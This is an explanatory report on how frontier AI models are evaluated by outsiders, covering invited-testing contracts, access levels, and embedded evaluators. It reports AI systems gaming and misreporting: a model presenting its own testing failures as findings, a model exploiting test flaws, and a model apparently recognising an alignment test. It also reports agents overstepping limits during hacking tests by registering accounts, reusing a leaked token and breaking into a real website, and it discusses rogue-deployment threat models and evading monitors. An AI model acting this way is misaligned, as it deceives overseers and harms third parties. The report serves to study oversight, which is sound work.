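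The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, then the best open model for this work, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, while the best closed models had reached 171. Its score fell between those of two OpenAI models released in March and April, which put it six to seven months behind. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older open models and found a gap of four to seven months (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

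The measured lag of open models also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. One explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily towards the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag.

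Even with no lag, a finding about an open model might not apply to a closed one. Models with similar abilities can behave very differently, because each developer trains its own model to refuse requests and adds its own filters. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That result does not show how often Claude refuses such tasks.

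Abilities can differ for similar reasons. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing working attacks before releasing the weights. Anyone who measures that skill in the downloaded model will underestimate what Moonshot could build.

Some findings from open models carry over to closed ones. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open models to devise strings of text that defeat safeguards, and the same strings often worked on ChatGPT but rarely on Claude. Open models are therefore good for developing attacks and measurement methods, but researchers still need an account to test whether these work on a closed model.

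### Two uninvited findings

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which developers often quote when they launch a model. The researchers sampled these contests and found that the site let some developers test several private versions of a model at once, without requiring them to release the versions or reveal which was which. They counted 43 private versions from Meta, 27 on the main ranking and 16 on the ranking for models that handle images.

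Testing many versions can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions, and chance shifts each one's measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the developer releases only that version and quotes its score, readers will mistake luck for quality. Fresh votes after the release would gradually remove this advantage. Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the top scorer is genuine.

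The site rejected the criticism, telling TechCrunch that it invited every developer to submit more models and that it treated nobody unfairly if one developer chose to submit more than another. A co-founder said the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. Several of the researchers had a stake in the result because they worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking and had not submitted private versions before the study. But the site's reply only addresses fairness between developers, and not the problem that readers of the ranking could not see that a score might be the best of 27 attempts.

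Epoch AI's test of real work needed no inside access either. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks like those its staff do, such as designing charts, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace, and one attempt without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for a person. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

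In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, even though these two lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

The test showed that the two models leading the benchmark index still fall short of what Epoch asks of its staff, which a customer could not have learned from the index. But the set of tasks is small, and Epoch's staff were grading work that might one day replace their own. Epoch has also taken money from OpenAI for a mathematics benchmark, though it still published an unflattering result about OpenAI's best model. The test could not show why models that lead on benchmarks fall short at this work. Finding out would probably require details of their training, which outsiders do not have.

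## The terms of invited testing

An outsider with an ordinary account sees only released models, with their safeguards on. To see more, an evaluator needs an invitation from the developer. In invited testing, the two sign an agreement that gives the evaluator access the public lacks, in exchange for accepting terms on what to test, how long to spend on it and what to publish. Some of these terms protect real secrets, while others give the developer more control over the result than secrecy requires. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, so its practice before the agreements of autumn 2026 is a good example of how an engagement runs from start to finish.

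### One engagement, step by step

The developer decides whether it wants an outside test, and then picks the tester. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to its members' internal ones, for use "where appropriate". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes also test models, but the description fits private evaluators, who cannot insist on testing an unreleased model.

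The developer also has a large say in the kind of test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds. In an independent evaluation, which gives outsiders the most freedom, they choose the questions and apply their own methods to an early version of a model. OpenAI arranged several for GPT-5, on subjects including scheming, hacking and planning laboratory work. In a methodology review, outsiders check OpenAI's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this for its open-weight model gpt-oss because it wanted to know how dangerous a criminal could make the model by retraining it, and few outsiders had the computing power to find out. The reviewers' advice changed the final tests, and OpenAI gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. In the third kind, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey.

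OpenAI's testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to the published excerpts, the tester must keep secret what it learns about OpenAI, the work it produces and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester bound by these terms can disclose them only if OpenAI has already made them public or gives permission. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results.

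OpenAI then provides access, usually to a model that is ready or nearly ready for public release. If it judges that a test requires more, it may add early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, or selected results from its own tests. Access can be very short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

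The results go to the developer, which can use them to decide whether to release the model. It often summarises them in a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks. Whether the evaluator can also publish its own report depends largely on the contract. The excerpts let an evaluator use its work in non-commercial research and academic publications if it submits the text first and OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the clause doesn't limit approval to those grounds, so an evaluator would struggle to show that a refusal on other grounds broke the contract.

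The contract also treats the outputs of non-public models as confidential, and it defines these as models, "including versions and snapshots", that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. It is therefore unclear whether a model's launch frees testers to publish findings about an early version, or about a version without safeguards, which the public never gets. Testers are most likely to find something alarming in those versions.

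A further excerpt, apparently from a different contract, is looser. It ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, though not those covering trade secrets, and it exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions. It also permits disclosures that a law or court requires. Neither excerpt lets a tester warn a regulator or the public on its own judgement. OpenAI published only excerpts, so the full contracts may contain a clause that allows this.

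OpenAI lists several evaluators' reports that were published after its review, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. It does not say how many reports it has refused or how much the drafts changed, so the list cannot show how OpenAI uses its approval power when it dislikes a finding.

### Levels of access

The case for deeper access goes back to Casper and colleagues, who argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that nobody can audit a model properly with black-box access, which only lets evaluators ask it questions and read the answers. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's parameters and its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token, or fine-tuning,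 which means training the model a little further on the evaluator's own data.

Charnock and colleagues describe a scale of three access levels that combines access to the model with the information and time an evaluator also needs.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers, including early versions, a version that never refuses, raw reasoning, and filters the tester can switch off | System prompt, outline of training topics, description of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
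| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | AL1 plus tool settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with a large jump in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | AL2 plus activations, custom training objectives and full access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or cases where release depends on the result |

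Even AL1 offers far more than a paying customer gets, and more than some invited testers have had. Evaluators spent a week on Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of 20 business days. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no frontier company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the companies.

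The levels describe the access companies have publicly reported giving, except for AL3, which goes a step further. They are therefore better for comparing agreements than for working out what a particular test needs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the three levels but places raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2, where Charnock and colleagues put them in AL1. The two sides of a contract promising "AL1 access" could therefore have different ideas of what the evaluator would see.

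### What shallow access misses

A tester with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and she will tend to try the ones she already suspects. Suppose the dangerous answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the model has a one-in-four chance of producing each token in turn. The chance of the full answer is 0.25^10, or about one in a million, so she would need to ask about three million times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If she could get log-probabilities for text she supplies, she could instead submit the answer once and multiply the ten token probabilities to find its chance. This works only for an answer she can write out beforehand.

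Fine-tuning also helps testers find abilities that a model's refusals hide. Safety training often teaches a model to refuse a dangerous request without removing the knowledge needed to answer it. A tester who sees only refusals may conclude that the model lacks the ability, when a little more training would bring it back. Black-box tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

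Short tests can miss abilities too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

The software around the model also matters because it determines which tools the model can use and how the model keeps track of a long task. OpenAI now sends evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to include at least one baseline run in Codex, its own coding product. This advice is useful, but it is one more thing evaluators need from the developer. A developer that kept its best methods to itself would make its model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than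 it is.

Evaluators can also overestimate a model if they lack time to read what it did. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When its reviewers went through the successes, they found that the model had exploited flaws in the tests to get some of them, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score could block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model answered almost every question correctly. An evaluator without access to the model's reasoning would have seen only this high score. Apollo had that access and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52 percent of these samples,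 against none in the comparison samples. The correct answers may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would act if it thought the stakes were real.

The evidence for full white-box access is less direct. Most of it comes from open-weight models, where researchers have examined the internals and found harmful behaviour that they missed by asking questions. It is reasonable to expect the same of closed models, but as of January 2026 no outsider had been able to check. The Future of Life Institute (2026) similarly argues to European regulators that tests through an API alone cannot find some of the most serious risks. Apollo's objection to testing only finished models is an argument for access to a model's development history as well as its internals.

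### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms for calling a test independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published its first standard, AEF-1, in 2025. Elizabeth Barnes of METR and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce helped write it, as did SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm. SecureBio has explained how it applies each of the standard's five conditions.

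The first condition is enough access and resources for the test. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and another without safety training or filters. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access", which leaves the evaluator and the company to argue over what is sufficient. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 also recommends sharing system prompts, details of training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses where relevant.

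The second condition is to limit conflicts of interest. SecureBio lets no developer control its work and accepts no payment that depends on a result. It asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and discloses whether they paid. The third condition is analytic autonomy, which means that the evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the results and writes the report. Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they do not decide its conclusions.

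Fourth, the evaluator must describe its methods and results well enough for readers to interpret them. SecureBio reports which version it tested, for how long and with what tools, and whether more access might have changed its view of the risk. Fifth, SecureBio will withhold trade secrets and details that could help someone build a weapon, but a company may not remove a result for being unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

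The third and fifth conditions are hard to reconcile with a contract that requires OpenAI to approve the text. Yet SecureBio has published its own report on GPT-5.5, which it tested before release. Presumably OpenAI either approved the report or had agreed to different terms. In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators who work inside the companies also have full editorial control.

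In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) harshly criticizes AEF-1, arguing that its check on evaluators' employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. The Forum could fix both problems by redrafting AEF-1.

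The problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access is much harder to fix. An evaluator that wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, and he argues that AEF-1 cannot remove that incentive. A rule can require evaluators to disclose payments, but an evaluator that is only hoping for another invitation has nothing to disclose.

### METR's assessment of four companies

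METR has described that pressure from its own experience. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was advancing. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed each company's use of AI rather than a single product, so the timing did not depend on a launch date.

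METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The terms were unusual. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished information METR could make public. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

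Any company could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had taken part and left after reading a bad private report, readers would have seen the same list of four names. The companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR would mention a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that no redactions were important to those conclusions except where the report said otherwise, but readers have to rely on its judgement.

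METR is frank about how its relationship with the companies affected its work. It offered them a quiet exit partly because it needs to stay on good terms with them, and it objected to relatively few redactions for the same reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer or regulator might have found those more useful than anything else in the report.

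METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to trust. Its account still shows how a company can influence a report it has no right to approve, because the evaluator anticipates what the company will tolerate and adjusts the design and wording accordingly. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. That seems right, since the exercise was voluntary and any participant could abandon it.

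### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons for these limits besides avoiding criticism. A model's parameters and training methods cost billions of dollars to develop, and a thief could copy them in far less time. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal part of a closed model's design. An evaluator that works for several competing companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

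The clearest precedent is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its parameters, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not take it back.

Outside tests also take up the developer's staff time. Employees have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a launch, when they are busiest. A long test may delay the release, or the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer describe the version customers get. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact person to reduce the work. Evaluators could also start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

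Developers gained another reason for caution in summer 2026. OpenAI (2026) described two sets of outside hacking tests in which its models acted on the live internet. The UK institute began one set on 25 July, with the cyber filters switched off to measure the models' underlying ability. It allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told the agents which networks they could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet.

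The institute counted 19 events outside the permitted boundary. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with real outside services and reused an access token that one of the other company's agents had left in public view. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the tests, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

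Irregular had reported its own incident to OpenAI on 29 July. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and the one that broke into a real website appears to have mistaken the site for part of the exercise.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Tighter isolation and faster reporting are sensible responses. Refusing to reduce safeguards would be harder to defend, because testers need them reduced to measure what a model could do if someone got past them. Keeping the tests in-house would not have removed the danger, as the break-in at Hugging Face had shown.

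### Which limits the security case supports

Hurel and colleagues, at the defence think tank RUSI, built a matrix that can be used to check the developers' security reasons one at a time. To build it, they held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier companies. The matrix sets types of access against risks such as model theft, tampering, accidental leaks and stolen passwords. They rate a combination as high risk if the access is the main thing that makes the harm possible, medium if it helps considerably, and low if it helps only a little.

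The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Most of their examples of real harm did not involve evaluators, so the matrix shows what could go wrong more than how often it does. Google supported the project, so the matrix probably does not understate the developers' concerns.

Every type of access carries some risk in the matrix. The risk is highest for the ability to change a model's internals and lowest for asking the model questions and seeing the results of internal tests. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long make every other risk worse.

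These ratings support keeping a model's parameters on the developer's servers, but not a blanket refusal to let outsiders study the internals, because a tester can examine activations through a controlled interface or on the company's premises without taking a copy. Fine-tuning also needs care, but tampering is dangerous mainly when it alters a model that other people go on to use. An evaluator who retrains an isolated copy leaves the customers' version unchanged, and Hurel and colleagues recommend isolated fine-tuning as one protection.

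Security is a weaker reason to withhold internal test results. An attacker could use them to find a model's vulnerabilities, so an evaluator should store them securely and keep them confidential, but this risk doesn't justify refusing to share them.

Restrictions on raw reasoning are harder to judge. A competitor can train a model on another model's answers, as OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing in 2025. Any paying customer could attempt that with ordinary answers, but raw reasoning could be more valuable to a copier, and customers of closed models usually can't see it. Developers therefore have a fair reason to log and cap its use. But evaluators would lose a lot if developers withheld it altogether, because raw reasoning changed the meaning of Apollo's result on GPT-5.5.

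Launch schedules and staff shortages explain short tests better than security does, and a company could ease both by starting earlier or assigning more people. Lingering accounts are a security risk, but the remedy is to close an evaluator's access promptly on the agreed date, whether that is after five business days or 20, so the risk does not explain a one-week test.

The developer's power to approve a whole report has the least support. Hurel and colleagues recommend contract terms on trade secrets, data deletion, breach reporting and responsible disclosure of dangerous abilities. None of these terms requires the developer to approve an evaluator's conclusions. A right to remove specific secrets would protect the same information, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted this arrangement in METR's pilot.

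## Evaluators working inside the companies

In embedded evaluation, staff of an outside organisation work inside a developer, where they can use internal systems and read internal documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such arrangements in autumn 2026. The evaluators see far more than most invited testers did, and where the terms are public, the company can redact a report but not block it. What the public learns therefore depends on how much each company can redact and which subjects its agreement excludes.

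### From a break-in to a pledge

The move toward evaluators working inside the companies began with the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Details of what OpenAI's models had done shook the AI field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR helped to investigate, and its staff went through thousands of logs and used company-issued laptops, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). This was a small embedded evaluation, though it began after the damage was done. From late August, a new case of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two, writes Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

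In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding evaluators. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI also backed the proposal. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

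The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a vaguer promise to the US government. They pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could keep that promise with a few days of ordinary invited testing. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI later presented its embedded programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) criticised the government's approach as dangerous self-policing.

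On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No frontier company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
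3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction happens within a time limit and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety.
4. The company does not retaliate against unflattering work, whether through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators can be confident of their funding even after bad findings.
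5. Evaluators get the access of the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk candidly with staff one to one.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan signed in a personal capacity. So did employees of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which would soon be working under such terms. These employees had a professional interest in generous access, but it is hard to see how their interest differs from the public's on editorial control and redaction.

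The negotiations were more contentious than the pledges suggested. On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so if such a ban exists, it presumably applies to individual staff rather than whole organisations. Even that would be a serious constraint in a field with so few qualified people.

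Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days after the Reuters report. OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### The case for going inside

The most direct argument for embedding evaluators is Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026. It gives three reasons why testing only a model's final version is too late or too narrow.

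Companies use their models internally long before they sell them. During that period, a model with goals of its own might start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, including whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

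An evaluator inside the company could examine unfinished versions, check which systems the monitors miss, and read records of real work, where the model was less likely to treat the task as a test. Outside evaluators usually have much less access. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them.

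The argument is convincing about the kinds of evidence evaluators need, but less so about where they need to work. A company can send logs and unfinished models through a secure connection, and in METR's spring assessment four companies shared unpublished information without hosting anyone permanently. Working in the office mainly adds conversation with employees, who can tell evaluators about documents they wouldn't otherwise know to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

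Another reason, according to Anthropic, is that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this information and give the public their evidence and conclusions. This is a reasonable answer to a real problem, as long as readers have grounds to trust the evaluator and the evaluator can report unfavorable findings.

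Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks. The comparison makes embedded evaluators seem more independent than they are. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can neither choose nor remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The arrangement is also commercially useful to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation above $2 trillion. 凤凰网 reports that the company's presentation to investors discussed safety at length.

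### What each evaluator was promised

The table compares the seven partnerships. Its main sources are Anthropic's announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the passages from OpenAI and Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. A dash means the table has no information on a term, though the parties may have settled or published it.

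| Evaluator and host | Length and staff | Systems opened | Contact with employees | Payment | Approval of staff | Redaction right | Limits on publication | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; length — | Internal tools and systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | None | — | Set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | No veto; METR may criticise redactions without revealing what they hide | — |
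| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Accenture at Anthropic | — | Access "comparable to an employee's" intended | Direct conversations intended | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years; fees — | — | — | — | — |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, including unfinished ones; training data; test results; monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in substance with others | — | — | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Employees' statements need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | OpenAI's dispute procedure; details — |
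| METR at OpenAI | — | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | — | None, under METR's general policy | — | Confidential information | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure; details — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; number of staff — | A few models, raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety documents | — | None; OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace | OpenAI approves each person | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No results on internal-only models | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
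| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | — | — | Confidential information | — | OpenAI's dispute procedure; details — |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and a workspace. METR can state publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because a public objection from METR could embarrass the company more than the redacted fact would have.

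Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This right was broader than the redaction categories in the October announcement suggested, though it may have applied only to that assessment.

Far less is public about Anthropic's other two evaluators. Anthropic names SecureBio as an evaluator, but it uses the phrase "employee-like access" when describing METR. Accenture's work includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it said many details of embedded evaluation were still open.

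Each evaluator at OpenAI has a defined job. METR is to examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess the company's monitoring systems.

Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The last claim supports the second and third, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence if a model could plan subversion undetected. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the remaining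 claims.

Apollo and its host, OpenAI, have already jointly tested OpenAI's training against scheming and studied how awareness of being observed affects models' behavior. That experience, which few other teams have, will save time, but it also means that Apollo may have to judge methods it has helped to study.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is the least like an evaluator. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's staff, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company. Yet Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models from the inside, which gives it some of the deepest technical access even though it reports mainly to OpenAI.

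### Results on unreleased models

Transluce will study how well OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scorer instead of doing the task) capture what models do. At least one of the models available for the study is internal-only, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about such models.

Suppose, for illustration, that Transluce reads 1,000 transcripts from a released model and 1,000 from an internal one, and OpenAI's deception test flags 10 in each set. Transluce finds 20 deceptive transcripts from the released model and 120 from the internal one, including the 10 flagged in each set. The test has caught half of the deceptive transcripts from the released model and one twelfth of those from the internal model.

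Transluce could publish the first result, explain its methods and perhaps quote some transcripts. It could also list the extra access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers would learn that the test misses about half of the deception in a product they can use. They might then assume that it works about as well on newer models, and the published figures would include nothing to contradict that.

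Transluce is allowed to tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Its announcement mentions this right in connection with redactions, and does not make clear whether it also covers the ban on internal results. If it does, Transluce could at least warn that the published figures might not hold for newer models. The announcement also does not address whether Transluce may publish the second result once OpenAI releases the model.

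OpenAI's leadership would know that the test had failed on the internal model, because the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The committee could then press for a better test. Ordinary invited testing did not reliably provide this benefit. Outsiders could not know about the failure, so they would still have to trust the committee to act.

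Developers have fair reasons to keep some results about unreleased models private. Scores on coding or science could reveal a product before its launch, and the model may change before customers get it. But these reasons do not justify banning every result. In the example, Transluce could report that the test missed eleven twelfths of the deception in "an unreleased model" while revealing almost nothing useful to a competitor.

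The ban also keeps the public from seeing evidence of what models do inside a company before release, which made the strongest case for embedding evaluators. An evaluator under these terms who had found the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in while the model was still internal could have warned the committee but not published the result. Apollo seems to have more freedom here, since its access includes unreleased models and one of its two reports is to cover internal use.

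### What employees tell the evaluator

An unusual restriction bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

An engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two days while a new model worked on internal code. If the logs Apollo can see have a two-day gap, Apollo can report the lapse as its own finding, subject to redaction, whether or not OpenAI consents to the engineer's account. If Apollo can't see those logs, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI attests to the lapse, readers learn of it on the company's word, which is stronger evidence than the word of an anonymous engineer.

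If OpenAI refuses, readers learn only that Apollo asked for an attestation, did not get it, and is less sure of some conclusion as a result. They don't learn what the engineer said, or whether OpenAI refused because the story was embarrassing, was wrong, or would take weeks to check.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose that 10 percent of the statements Apollo submits are damaging to OpenAI, and that the company declines to attest to half of the damaging ones but only 5 percent of the harmless ones. The chance that a refused statement is damaging is then

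(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

Here, a refusal raises a reader's suspicion from 10 percent to 53 percent. If OpenAI declined half of all statements whatever their content, suspicion would stay at 10 percent and readers would learn nothing from a refusal. Apollo's right to report refusals is therefore most useful if it also reports how many attestations it requested and received. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether a company is hiding bad news or just signs very little.

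The rule guards against publishing claims from employees who are mistaken, repeating gossip or aware of only half of a story. An evaluator should check a serious allegation before publishing it, as a newspaper would. But a newspaper can rely on a second source or on its own judgement of the first, while Apollo needs either OpenAI's signature or evidence it can establish for itself. OpenAI also decides which records Apollo sees, so it influences how often Apollo can publish without the signature.

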